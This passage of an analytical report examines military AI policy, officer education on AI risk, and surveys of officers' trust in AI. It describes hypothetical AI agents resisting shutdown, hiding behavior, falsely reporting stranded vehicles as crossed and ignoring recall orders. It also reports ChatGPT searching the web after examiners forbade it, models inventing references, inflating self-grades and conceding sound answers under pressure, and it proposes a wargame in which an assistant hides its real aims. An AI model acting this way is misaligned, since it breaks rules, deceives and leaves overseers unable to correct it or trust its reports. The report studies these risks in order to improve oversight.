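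The 2023 definition of "failure" is also broad. It includes a system's inability to perform "as intended or designed." A weapon that maximized a badly chosen score would arguably count, because it would be performing as designed but not as intended. The definition lists possible causes, including human error, coding mistakes, jamming, decoys and cyberattacks, but it does not list a wrong objective. Although the Department of Defense made clear that the list is incomplete, engineers under a deadline will probably test for the listed causes.

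The directive also requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming weapons are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. An official at either review could ask what score the engineers used as the training objective and what the weapon might do to raise it, but the directive does not specifically require this.

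### What "governable" requires

In February 2020, the defense secretary adopted five ethical principles for AI, under which it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A 2023 rewrite of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons added these principles, a flowchart and a working group, among other additions that lengthened it from 15 pages to 24. Breaking Defense reported that the rewrite imposed no major new limits on autonomous weapons.

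"Governable" is the principle closest to AI safety. It commits the Department of Defense to building AI that can "detect and avoid unintended consequences," and to making sure that a system already in use can be disconnected or switched off if it starts behaving in ways nobody intended.

This is partly loss-of-control language. Under the 2023 directive, people can direct a weapon using their own judgment, correct it by rapidly reprogramming it, and stop it by deactivating it. The governable principle also applies whether the unintended behavior comes from a bug, an enemy or a wrong goal. An officer who wanted to raise misalignment in a design review could cite existing policy without mentioning superintelligence.

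The principle does not cover a system that tries to avoid being shut down. It treats deactivation as a feature that engineers install and test, which suits a missile with a radio link that either works or fails. A more capable agent with a reason to avoid shutdown, like the advanced version of the truck program, might hide the behavior that would make people want to shut it down. The department could require engineers to test whether an agent resists shutdown by giving it a task that shutdown would interrupt and a way to delay the order, then checking whether it does so.

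Another problem is that, read literally, the wording requires the AI itself to be able to detect unintended consequences. This works for a drone that detects ice on its camera, but a misaligned system might not classify the consequences of its actions as unintended, or might have no reason to report them. In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, the outside panel that proposed the principles, had called for "human or automated" disengagement, but the adopted text does not specify who or what detects the problem or turns the system off.

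Detecting and switching off a misbehaving system also depends on someone monitoring it after it enters service. In October 2026 the GAO published a review of 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects, including systems for identifying targets and processing surveillance. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of the 10 officials surveyed did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets, six guidelines from 2021 that grew out of the earlier principles. Some projects were at an early stage, and most teams had at least begun to follow the tenets. The sample is too small to estimate a rate for the whole department.

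In 2023 the department authorized its Responsible AI Division, which helps teach the guidelines, to hire 10 people. By February 2026 it had filled three of the positions. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told NPR that the tenets were "not a department instruction," although the department had signaled that people should implement them.

### The systems that the directive leaves out

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems, and it excludes cyberspace capabilities and unarmed platforms. It would not cover Donovan or the agent that sent back convoy reports. If the patrol drone that crossed a maritime boundary in the earlier example was unarmed, the directive would not cover its decision to disregard a recall order either.

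The exclusions made sense when the department mainly feared that a machine would shoot the wrong person, but they are much less suited to the danger of losing control of an AI. An AI agent built to break into enemy networks would already have the skills to copy itself to other computers. The ethical principles apply to AI outside weapons, but they do not require such an agent to go through the directive's two senior reviews.

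*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating a whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Reviewers would then have to examine software that picks out targets and passes them on, even if a separate missile did the damage. The definition would still leave out the convoy agent. A review based on what an AI system has access to would cover both, but busy officials would also have to review a great many harmless programs.

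### The rewrite of 2026

As of March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed the January 2023 version of the directive as the latest. On June 5, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department to make another update by September 3 and to review the directive every year after that. CSIS noted that the directive had never had a fixed revision schedule before. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the directive needed tighter definitions but no overhaul. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline.

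The status of the 2020 principles is also uncertain. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the order was a sign that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. The principles remain part of the 2023 directive, so they bind weapons developers unless a new version changes or drops them.

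The presidential memorandum contains two definitions that are closer to AI safety than anything in the directive. "Controllability" means being able to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed." "Steerability" is the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues a given set of objectives, which is very nearly a definition of alignment. The White House wants every AI system that national security agencies adopt to be steerable and controllable, and it told the agencies to prioritize research on both.

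A program manager could base a serious safety requirement on those definitions, but the memorandum doesn't explain how to tell whether a system has the objectives it was given, or what to do with a useful system that fails. Its definition of AI incident response is narrower, covering degraded performance and lost or leaked data, with malfunctions and attacks as examples. An agent that skillfully pursued the wrong goal might show no degradation, so its users could reasonably be unsure whether there was an incident to report.

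The memorandum is much more specific about control by outsiders. It requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that service members depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The requirement followed a dispute in which the Pentagon acted against Anthropic after the company refused to remove limits on the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The fear now extends to suppliers as well as hackers, but it is still mostly a fear of losing control to another party.

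There is a good argument for that rule, since a commander cannot base plans on software that a vendor might switch off during a battle. But a developer is often the first to learn that a model has a dangerous flaw, and under this rule it would need the government's agreement before making a material change. If officials took a month to decide, the flawed model might stay in service throughout. The White House could reduce that danger with a standing procedure for emergency corrections.

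A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite, asking how the department would protect service members and allies if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise human judgment. Shorter testing would make misalignment especially easy to miss. Testers can find many ordinary malfunctions by running a weapon a few hundred times, but to find misalignment they have to design situations that could lead a system to pursue the wrong goal, which takes longer.

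### NATO and Britain

NATO's AI strategy of October 2021 includes a governability principle that closely resembles the American one. Both call for the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to deactivate systems that show unintended behavior. NATO added a requirement for appropriate interaction between people and machines, and it described deactivation as one of several possible steps, which leaves room for milder ones such as removing an agent's access to a database. The allies revised the strategy in 2024 and kept the principles, though each government applies them through its own rules.

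The British Ministry of Defence's Joint Concept Note 1/18, *Human-Machine Teaming*, began with how to divide work between people and machines. It argued in 2018 that advantage would go to the forces that best combined the two. Like the American doctrine note, it is not binding, because a concept note only explores how a force might fight in the future.

The ministry's Defence AI Strategy followed in June 2022, with a companion policy on the ethical use of AI. The ministry ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement." That phrase has the same weakness as the American one about human judgment, because somebody still has to decide what is appropriate. But the ministry did at least state plainly that some weapons would be unacceptable.

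In its civilian National AI Strategy of 2021, the British government had already said that it took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence." This was more direct than the Air Force's request that Airmen consider AGI, because it identified what might be wrong with such a system. But it only expressed concern and gave British officers no test to apply to a piece of software.

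JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the ministry published in November 2024, is closer to what that officer would need. Its first part is a directive that defense organizations must follow when they develop or use AI. It covers AI in general, including systems that are not weapons, and makes named senior officers responsible for AI in their parts of the ministry. A British version of the convoy agent would therefore come under the rules, and the colonel would know whom to ask before giving the agent access to the reporting database.

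## What are officers taught about AI risk?

Under the British rules, a colonel knows whom to consult about an AI agent, but the colonel also needs to know which questions to ask, and that depends largely on education.

Courses can deal with AI in three different ways. A major studying river crossings at a staff college could use AI as a study aid, by having a chatbot summarize a history of the 1945 Rhine crossings. A class on AI literacy would explain how the technology works and where it is useful, including why software trained on photographs of dry riverbanks misjudges a flooded one. A class on misalignment and loss of control would cover a case in which engineers rewarded an AI agent for getting vehicles across on schedule, and it learned to report stranded vehicles as having crossed safely. The major would learn how to check for false reports and what to do if the agent worked around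 an order to stop. This third kind of teaching is by far the hardest to find in American military education.

### Who decides what the colleges teach

The Joint Chiefs of Staff require every joint program to cover "disruptive technology," but a college could meet that requirement with a lesson on hypersonic missiles. In one of six learning areas, they also ask officers to weigh technological change, along with political, economic and other forces, when identifying threats and risks. A lesson on AI escaping human control would fit in that area, but no college has to offer one.

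A special area of emphasis would be a stronger tool. Joint Chiefs of Staff policy requires the office that proposes a topic to draft learning outcomes for each phase of joint education and recommend lesson guides. A council of college heads and Joint Staff officials sees the list of proposed topics before it goes to the chairman. After the chairman approves it, the Joint Staff checks that colleges comply. Someone who wanted every war college to discuss misalignment would have to write much of the lesson, but would not have to persuade each dean separately.

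AI was not among the six topics that the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Special Areas of Emphasis for Joint Professional Military Education* (2019) listed for academic years 2020 and 2021. The topics ranged from space and nuclear deterrence to writing clear and concise military advice. Technology came up mainly under competition with China and Russia. The Joint Chiefs still listed these topics on their education page beside the 2024 policy as of April 2025, though they may have issued a newer list without posting it there. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2024) mentioned "emerging technological challenges" in the foreword to their July 2024 vision for military education but did not name any.

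The Department of Defense published a strategy for AI education in 2020. It grouped people by what they would do with AI, from senior leaders who set policy to staff who only use the tools, and its subtitle gave the goal as an "AI ready force to accelerate adoption." People who have to speed up adoption have more reason to learn what AI can do than to study the systems a commander should refuse.

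Each college then fills in the details, and vague guidance leads to uneven teaching even in much older subjects, such as nuclear deterrence. The GAO found that the department's guidance did not define nuclear deterrence, which made it harder for the colleges to agree on what it meant. It found some deterrence content in 12 of 37 core courses at the National Defense University and 5 of 17 at the Army's Command and General Staff College. Auditors counting lessons on AI misalignment would also need a definition first, or the colleges would disagree about whether to include a lesson on biased data.

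### The price of a lesson

Kelly John Ward, a professor of strategy at the National War College, described in *Educating Senior Service College Students on Emerging and Disruptive Technologies* (2021) what happened when the college's dean asked for material on emerging technology. Ward called time on the academic calendar a war college's "most precious resource" and thought that adding an important topic meant removing an equally important one. Colleges were arguing about this long before they had to fit in AI, and Wadle and Venable (2025) began their account in *Breadth or Depth* with an editors' note from 1981.

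To choose a technology to teach, Ward compared a list of emerging military technologies with a list of commercial ones. Only AI and quantum computing appeared on both, and Ward chose AI because it suited a curriculum about competition between great powers. Ward's two learning objectives were for students to understand the vocabulary and concepts of AI and machine learning, and to understand their applications and capabilities, "as well as some of the limitations and concerns."

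In the 2021 academic year, the College of Information and Cyberspace was the only National Defense University college that taught a block on AI in its core courses. The other senior colleges relied mostly on electives and guest speakers. Ward proposed a block of one or two lessons with readings, a speaker and a seminar, which some deans thought was enough to meet the Joint Chiefs' intent. Ward also considered a group exercise but warned that it would take a lot of time.

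Ward proposed six questions for the seminar. One was how to keep China from gaining an advantage through AI, and another was which "vulnerability or safety issue" worried students most, with brittleness, unpredictability, bias and ethics as examples. If a two-hour seminar gave each question equal time, the safety question would get 20 minutes. Misalignment could come up under unpredictability, but only if a student or instructor already knew about it.

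Ward also listed 12 sample readings with short summaries. None of the summaries mentions alignment or loss of control. The readings closest to those topics are a Stockholm research institute's primer comparing narrow and general AI, and an article on the unintended consequences of using AI on the battlefield. The list also includes "AI and the Urgency of Finishing First," from War Room.

Ward wrote that AI "does not understand strategy" and can only carry out a specific task. That was a fair description in 2021. But most officers attend a war college only once, so a lieutenant colonel who learned it that year could be advising on AI purchases today with a five-year-old understanding of the technology. Lessons on how to question a system would stay useful longer than lessons on what systems can do.

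### What the course descriptions promise

Most war colleges do not routinely publish complete syllabi with reading lists, so outsiders have to rely on catalog entries, press releases and faculty articles. These show what a course is meant to cover, but not what instructors say in class.

The clearest example of AI literacy teaching is AI Basics, an elective at the Command and General Staff College. In the U.S. Army's *New Army Command and General Staff College course creates AI sharpshooters*, the instructor, Lieutenant Colonel Timothy Williams, calls AI "just another weapon system." On the first day he asks how many students know how their rifle works, then promises to explain in the same depth how AI is built and trained.

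Comparing AI to a rifle is a good way to take the mystery out of it. Soldiers learn to strip a rifle and clear it when it jams, and an officer who understands training data will likewise be quicker to see why a system has failed. But an AI system, unlike a rifle, can learn to perform well in testing and then pursue a different goal in battle. Williams plans to explain how AI is trained, so he could add this difference in a few minutes, and the truck-readiness program would be enough to illustrate it.

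The Naval Postgraduate School's *Artificial Intelligence for Military Use Certificate* goes much further. Officers and civilians take four graduate courses by video over four quarters. The goal is a "basic understanding of artificial-intelligence capabilities to enable good decisions on procurement" and use. These students may later write contracts for AI agents, so they would benefit from a class on misalignment. A buyer who understood misalignment could require a company to show how its agent behaves when breaking a rule would raise the agent's score. The courses may already cover this, but the stated goal mentions only capabilities.

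Recent changes at the Air War College point toward conventional fighting. According to MilitarySpot's *Air War College Develops Strategic Air Force Leaders*, the college revamped nearly all its electives, research options and concentrations for the 2026 academic year to focus on lethality and joint warfighting. A new core course covers the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. The course could include discussion of how armies use AI, but the announcement emphasizes airpower, nuclear coercion and the defense industry.

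Course documents sometimes treat AI as a matter of academic honesty. In *Educating the AI-Ready Warfighter*, Christopher Smith (2025), an Air Force oral surgeon assigned to the Air War College, criticized rules such as "AI use is forbidden in the production of this paper" as too broad to enforce. He cited two of the college's course documents from the 2025 academic year. Students under such a rule learn to avoid AI until graduation, whereas the Air Force, in its doctrine note, wants them to be "AI fluent."

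Reading lists outside the classroom are easier to find. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), from the Donovan Research Library (unrelated to the Donovan software), is a bibliography for soldiers at the Army's Maneuver Center. The first book listed is George Takach's *Cold War 2.0*, about AI in the contest between China, Russia and America. The second is Martin Ford's *Rule of the Robots*, a general survey that discusses the danger of losing control of superintelligent machines. An officer could therefore find the subject through an Army library even if no course covered it.

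### Lacey and Woessner

The liveliest public argument about AI in military classrooms concerns its use as a study aid. James Lacey started it in War on the Rocks with *Peering into the Future of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Classroom* (2025), which argued that colleges had already lost the fight to restrict AI. After questioning dozens of students, he believed that well over half were using it, and he saw no effective way to monitor them. He wrote that the essay might be the last he produced without AI help, but a note at the end credits ChatGPT with drafting parts of it, especially the conclusion.

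Lacey's best argument is that AI could make teaching more demanding. He planned to stop grading written work, split each seminar into two groups of seven or eight, and question students closely enough to expose anyone who was unprepared. Before class, students would teach themselves with whole books, AI-written study guides and a chatbot for each topic. He had already built a chatbot that played Xi Jinping in wargames. When students did write, they would hand in their prompts so he could follow their thinking.

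Lacey also reported that one student had used AI to study his online writings and predict his exam questions. The student's list included all four questions Lacey asked. Lacey offered this as evidence of what AI can do, but it also shows a weakness in his plan, because a student who can predict the questions may prepare a few answers and skip the rest of the course.

Six months later, Matthew Woessner, a dean at the National Defense University who had taught at the Army War College, replied in *A Guide to Collaborating With AI in the Military Classroom* (2025). He agreed that bans were unrealistic. His best argument is that he and Lacey can use AI well only because they spent decades learning without it. A student who has never read a treaty will not notice when a chatbot has misread one. Woessner wanted colleges to set regular checkpoints at which students work without AI, including oral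 examinations, handwritten tests and class discussions, much as schools teach arithmetic before they allow calculators.

Lacey and Woessner disagree less than their exchange suggests. Lacey's small tutorials would also test students without AI, provided they keep their laptops closed. The two still disagree about whether officers need to write unaided. Lacey thought AI would do most of officers' professional writing anyway, while Woessner thought people learn to reason partly by doing the writing themselves. Neither had results comparing students taught in the two ways. Until someone does, Woessner's plan is the safer choice, because an officer who can write without AI can learn to use it later.

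Woessner noticed that Army War College students readily challenged their classmates but were strangely deferential to AI. He wanted instructors to make students scrutinize every AI answer in class, asking what it left out and whether another system would describe the dispute differently.

In his main example, Woessner asked ChatGPT whether a country must obey the Geneva Convention when its enemy breaks it, and ChatGPT said yes. Woessner objected, relying on articles about states that have not accepted the convention, and kept pressing until ChatGPT conceded. He meant this to show a machine presenting a contested opinion as settled law. But most international lawyers would agree with ChatGPT's first answer where the enemy has joined the convention and then violated it. (Woessner was discussing the bombing of Japan, which took place four years before the 1949 convention that protects civilians.)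 ChatGPT seems to have given up a defensible answer because a confident professor kept pushing. Students who learn only to distrust a chatbot's assertions would miss this failure, since the chatbot ends up agreeing with them.

### The programmer's invisible hand

Woessner came closest to discussing alignment when he warned students about the "invisible hand" of the programmer. Developers decide which answers an AI system should withhold or soften, and users may not notice. When Woessner asked ChatGPT to proofread a paragraph that mentioned Israel's war against Hamas, it stopped and returned a message that it could not respond. He suggested giving several AI systems the same trolley problems, in which someone must choose who dies, so that students could see how the systems' rules differ.

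The exercise would be a good one, and it raises the question of whose values a military AI should have. But Woessner assumed that the behavior was deliberate. Most of a model's behavior comes from training rather than written rules, and training sometimes produces behavior that nobody chose. The refusal to correct grammar may well be an example, since it is hard to see who would want that. A student who always looks for the programmer's hidden purpose could overlook behavior that the programmers didn't expect.

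The same exercise could cover both possibilities. After comparing the answers, students could read what each developer says its model should do and look for cases where the model does something else. Woessner's other worry, that an adversary might sabotage the AI that officers rely on, would need a different lesson, because in that case someone intended the bad behavior.

### Thirty papers and an oral examination

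Lacey also tested AI as a grader. He described his standards in a few sentences and gave an AI tool 30 old student papers. It gave each paper the same grade he had. He then asked for five strengths and five weaknesses of each paper, and judged the AI's comments better than his own in about half the cases and at least as good in the rest.

This is impressive but hard to interpret, because Lacey did not report how widely the grades varied. If 24 of the papers had earned an A-minus, a program that gave every paper an A-minus would have matched those 24 grades. He also judged the comments himself, knowing which ones he had written. A better test would have several professors grade the same papers independently and check whether the AI's grades differed from theirs more than theirs differed from one another.

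In February and March 2026, faculty at the Army War College gave four AI systems the oral examination that students take after their core courses. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) describes the trial, called MilBench, which used three panels with eight volunteer examiners. A student normally answers three questions from a list of 12, speaking for about five minutes on each, and then faces ten minutes of follow-up. The panels asked each AI system two or three questions by voice and graded it on how well it integrated course concepts, thought strategically and communicated. They gave the systems no course materials.

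| AI system | Average grade, out of 4.333 | What the examiners noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.98 (A) | Long, well-organized answers, but it conceded a planning error the moment an examiner raised it. |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 3.38 (B+) | Correct but brief and repetitive answers. It searched the internet after the examiners had forbidden it. |
| Grok 4.2 | 3.38 (B+) | A confident start that shrank to bullet points, in a tone one panel called "flippant." |
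| Gemini 3.1 | 3.28 (B+) | A strong first answer, then a steady decline. It graded itself well above the examiners' marks. |

Boyce and colleagues concluded that all four systems passed. That is slightly generous, because students must earn at least a B in every category and ChatGPT's lowest category grade was a B-minus. Some of the AI examinations also lasted only 15 minutes, while a student's usually lasts about an hour. But students know the 12 starting questions in advance and spend months on the curriculum, so they had more chance to prepare than the AI systems did.

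Claude's lead was large and appeared with all three panels. The statistical test probably overstates its certainty, because several grades came from the same conversation and one good conversation would raise them all. The examiners also knew they were grading AI, and some were much harsher than others. Boyce and colleagues suggested that future examiners read anonymous transcripts, which would hide whether they were grading AI but also lose the live exchange that made the trial interesting.

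All four systems tended to back down under follow-up questions, as ChatGPT had with Woessner. An officer who challenges an AI system's plan to find out whether it is sound learns very little if the system agrees with every objection. Boyce and colleagues noted that students under examination pressure sometimes back down too, but thought a student who pushes back shows a real engagement with the subject that none of the systems showed. These models date from early 2026, so newer ones may back down less often.

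ChatGPT ran several internet searches after explicit instructions not to use outside sources, and these deserve more attention than they received. It also invented a reference to a curriculum it had never seen. Boyce and colleagues reported both alongside its factual mistakes. The searches may have come from a simple fault in the product, but an examiner would want to rule out a system that breaks a rule because doing so produces a better answer. The college has published its examination prompt and rubrics for other schools to use, so a faculty could easily test this by banning searches on some questions that are easy to answer from memory and others that are nearly impossible without a search. If the system broke the rule only on the hard questions, the examiners would have reason to investigate further.

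Human students can pass the same examination without knowing anything about AI. The Army War College does not mention AI in the descriptions of its core courses on the theory of war, strategic leadership, national security policy, campaigning and defense management. Boyce and colleagues want the college to teach "strategic thinking with AI" and to reward judgment over recall. An examiner could start by asking a colonel when to reject an AI system's advice and how to tell whether the system had disobeyed its instructions.

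### Proposals from 2026

Some reformers want to overhaul what officers study. In *The Next School of War*, Jensen and Tracy (2026) complained that students spend more time reading about the Peloponnesian War than reviewing modern war plans. Brigadier General Matthew Tracy is president of Marine Corps University, and Benjamin Jensen is helping to carry out the reforms there. They are moving toward a classified curriculum on fighting in every domain at once, with advanced wargames and AI experiments in which officers test ideas about military advantage. The U.S. Naval War College hosted its first conference on AI in analytical wargaming in September 2026.

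Classified courses could be a good place to teach about loss of control, because instructors could discuss how real systems had failed and which ones could access weapons or networks. But experiments designed to find an advantage may not reveal control problems, since a system that wins the game by ignoring an order may look like a good system. To detect these problems, the organizers would have to record when a system disobeys orders as carefully as they record when it wins.

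In *AI in Military Education*, written for the Center for International Maritime Security in November 2026, Augier and Porchia were more concerned with what AI does to the people who use it. They looked beyond hallucination, in which chatbots make things up, to "cognitive offloading," in which people hand over mental effort and stop learning. They described the effects with three terms borrowed from medicine. A lieutenant who always has AI write the patrol plan may never learn to write one (never-skilling) or may pick up a bad method from it (mis-skilling). A major who once planned well may forget how (deskilling).

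This extends Ringquist and Thompson's worry about moral judgment to ordinary professional skills. Augier and Porchia thought instructors could reduce the danger by using AI in class in ways that keep students thinking, a position closer to Woessner's than to a ban. These skills also matter for controlling AI, because a staff that cannot plan without its AI system cannot switch it off and keep working.

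Smith's proposals for the Air Force include the most detailed rules. Students could use commercial chatbots for unclassified work if they disclosed it, but sensitive work would require approved systems on secure networks. Smith also worried that AI would repeat the biases in its training data and make officers think alike. To show that language models are unreliable, Smith cited a post with "Why I'm Not (Very) Worried about GPT-n" in its title. It appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people often debate whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

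The department statement on the Pentagon's review of every war college does not mention AI. According to the Department of War's *Task Force to Ensure Senior Service Colleges Focus on Building Warfighters*, Hegseth wanted a curriculum that builds "warfighters rather than social justice warriors." The statement, reposted by the advocacy group STARRS, dates the order to March 12, 2026, and describes a 90-day review of faculty and curricula with an emphasis on strategy, history, high standards and merit.

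### A lesson that needs no extra hour

Very little of this debate concerns AI systems that pursue the wrong goal or resist correction. Lacey and Woessner argued about how students should learn, while Augier and Porchia discussed how students might stop learning. Smith worried mainly about errors, bias and leaks. Woessner's invisible hand could have led to a discussion of control, but Woessner turned to the biases of programmers. ChatGPT's forbidden searches could have done so too, but Boyce and colleagues turned to the limits of AI as a strategist. Classified courses and unpublished lessons may cover these risks better.

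Ward's objection about time is still the most serious obstacle, so the quickest approach would be to use an exercise that a college already runs. Before a wargame, an instructor could secretly tell the staff's AI assistant to keep one brigade out of danger whatever the commander wanted, and to give other reasons for its advice. Afterward, the instructor would ask whether anyone had noticed that the brigade never fought, and what they had thought of the assistant's explanations. If nobody had noticed, the class could discuss what they should have checked, such as whether the advice changed when they moved the brigade to a safer place on the map.

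The assistant in this game would be following a hidden order, so the game would not reproduce how misalignment arises by accident in AI training. But the officers would face the same problem of working out a persuasive adviser's real aims from its behavior.

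## How far do officers trust AI?

People may accept bad advice from an AI system (automation bias) or reject good advice (algorithm aversion). Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the 1988 shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 as a case of aversion. In their account, the combat system aboard the USS Vincennes correctly identified the plane as an airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and fired. Since 2023, researchers have tried to measure both errors, and trust more generally, among officers and cadets.

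### Rating imaginary systems

In October 2023 Paul Lushenko, an Army officer who teaches at the Army War College, ran a conjoint experiment with students at the Army and Naval War Colleges. The officers rated their trust in a series of imaginary AI systems, whose features he varied at random, on a scale from one (strong distrust) to five (strong trust). In the scenario, described in *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026), the US Army uses a new AI technology in a large war against an equally strong enemy. An officer might read about a fully autonomous ground system that collects intelligence with moderate precision, saves about 200 soldiers and causes about 20 civilian deaths, and then about an aircraft that carries out strikes under partial human control.

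The method is useful because people often can't say how much each feature influenced them. If the features vary independently, a researcher can compare the average ratings of highly precise and less precise systems, and the other differences should roughly cancel out.

Lushenko varied nine features: the platform, its purpose, its precision, its autonomy, civilian deaths, soldiers saved, contribution to the mission, regulation, and which other country had adopted the technology. The table shows the main effects, converted from the zero-to-one scale he used for the analysis back to the five-point scale.

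| Change in the imaginary system | Average change in trust, in points |
|---|---|
| Civilian deaths at the highest level instead of 0–2 | −1.2 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.4 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with a person | −0.4 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.4 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.3 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.2 |

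Civilian deaths mattered to officers far more than any other factor in the table. Autonomy mattered most when the system carried out strikes. One officer wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" from strike systems that left no human to hold accountable.

Lushenko emphasized international oversight, but officers trusted systems under US regulation almost exactly as much, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. He had also expected officers to trust AI more if an adversary was using it, but they did not. That makes sense, because China's adoption of a technology may make officers want it without giving them much reason to believe it works. One officer thought China might have learned how to counter the technology.

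The officers' average ratings look more like mild trust than the skepticism Lushenko attributed to them. Even fully autonomous systems averaged about 3.4 out of 5, and systems with the highest civilian toll averaged 2.9, just below the midpoint.

### What the ratings can support

The sample was small. In *Trust but verify*, an earlier account of the survey, Lushenko (2024) reported nearly 100 usable responses, which produced more than 800 ratings because each officer judged nine systems. He called it a convenience sample that did not represent the US military. Collecting several ratings from each officer makes the estimates for this group more precise, but it does not make the group more representative of officers outside the two colleges. The officers' answers were fairly stable, agreeing 87 percent of the time when Lushenko showed them the same system at the start and end of the survey.

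Lushenko acknowledged that some combinations were unrealistic and that a survey cannot reproduce the anxiety and lost sleep of a crisis. Another problem is that the 2026 article presents the results as evidence about AI in "strategic-level decision-making," but the officers read about a technology with a platform, a precision level and a body count, which sounds much more like a weapon than an adviser in a war room. In 2024 Lushenko had described the same survey as a study of trust on the battlefield. He argued that officers probably apply similar standards at every level of war, but his other experiment that October found their trust depended on the level.

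Before rating each system, officers in the experiment also learned how many civilians had died and how much the system had helped the mission. Lushenko defined trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. A commander has to make that decision before knowing the outcome, so the ratings may partly measure approval of good results.

### Approving what they distrust

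*US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) describes the other experiment, which took place at the same two colleges. Lushenko randomly assigned officers to five groups. Four groups read about AI that worked at either the tactical or the strategic level, under either human or machine oversight. The fifth read a version that specified neither the level nor the oversight. All the officers then rated their trust in the technology and their support for it.

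Officers were most wary of AI that made strategic decisions under machine oversight. Their trust in it was 18.8 percent lower than in the comparison group, and their support for it was 18.3 percent lower. Lushenko called this arrangement "singleton" warfare, although he meant one country's AI general rather than the world ruler Zweibelson had in mind. When people oversaw the strategic AI, trust was 10.5 percent lower than in the comparison group.

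Surprisingly, support for "minotaur" warfare, in which a machine directs people in combat, was about 6.5 percent higher than in the comparison group, and officers supported it significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko called this a trust paradox and suggested that officers may feel obliged to accept forms of warfare that go against their own preferences. He discussed the result with Sparrow and Henschke in a 2024 podcast, *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, and said that senior officers had been "enculturated to support capabilities they don't trust" by leaders who call AI game-changing.

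The experiment did not test that explanation. A less troubling one is that officers may support using a machine they distrust because the alternative is worse. For example, an officer may reasonably support sending an unreliable robot into a minefield if the alternative is sending a soldier. This becomes dangerous when officers keep their doubts to themselves, because the official record will then show only that they approved the system.

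Lushenko also asked whether officers might support giving some control of nuclear weapons to tactical AI they did not trust. He conceded the idea might seem outlandish and said it needed far more testing. The experiment varied only the level of decision and the type of oversight, so it provides little evidence about nuclear weapons, where officers would have very different reasons for caution.

### Younger and more trusting

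In November 2023 Lushenko gave the conjoint survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at civilian universities. The cadets trusted AI more than the war college students did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly if those systems contributed greatly to the mission.

In *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024), Lushenko and Sparrow questioned the common assumption that junior personnel will readily trust AI. Kahn and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that military respondents can trust AI in theory but remain conservative about how forces should use and oversee it. On the podcast, Lushenko said that cadets could be trained to trust and support minotaur warfare about as much as they already trusted AI in strategic decisions.

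Whether that would be an improvement depends on how trustworthy the machines are. Adam Henschke, a philosopher on the podcast, distinguished between people's trust in a system and whether the system deserves it. His colleague Robert Sparrow added that people who grow up with a technology may understand it better than their elders, or may simply have stopped noticing its faults. Researchers can't distinguish between these possibilities with a survey of attitudes; they have to give people advice that is sometimes wrong and see whether they follow it.

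### Friend or enemy?

Kahn and colleagues ran this test at West Point in May 2025. They emailed 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the experiment for a tiny amount of course credit. The comparison group was 702 people from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022, all of them 25 or younger and all of whom had attended university.

Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they faced ten more with a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most of these rounds they gave an answer, received advice labelled as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The test described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in training. The advice was right or wrong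 at random. Kahn and colleagues measured errors in the first five of the ten rounds, where the drawing was clear enough for respondents to check the advice themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice (automation bias) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch to the AI's correct answer (algorithm aversion) | 44.4% | 45.1% |

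Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice less than half as often as the public did. The AI gave wrong advice in about half of the rounds analyzed. In those rounds, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets switched to the wrong answer 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI. The cadets' figure rests on only 20 mistakes, but the difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

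The aversion figures are probably much too high. The cadets completed 1,180 of the clearer rounds and received AI advice in about 44 percent of them, or roughly 520. Kahn and colleagues wrote that they selected rounds in which the AI contradicted the respondent's first answer. Since the AI was as likely to be wrong as right, that should have left about 260 rounds, but the table has 516, so it appears to include rounds in which the AI and the cadet agreed. A cadet who identified the plane correctly, received the same answer from the AI and kept it would then count as having rejected good advice. The automation bias figures don't have this problem, because a cadet who already agreed with the AI could not switch to its answer.

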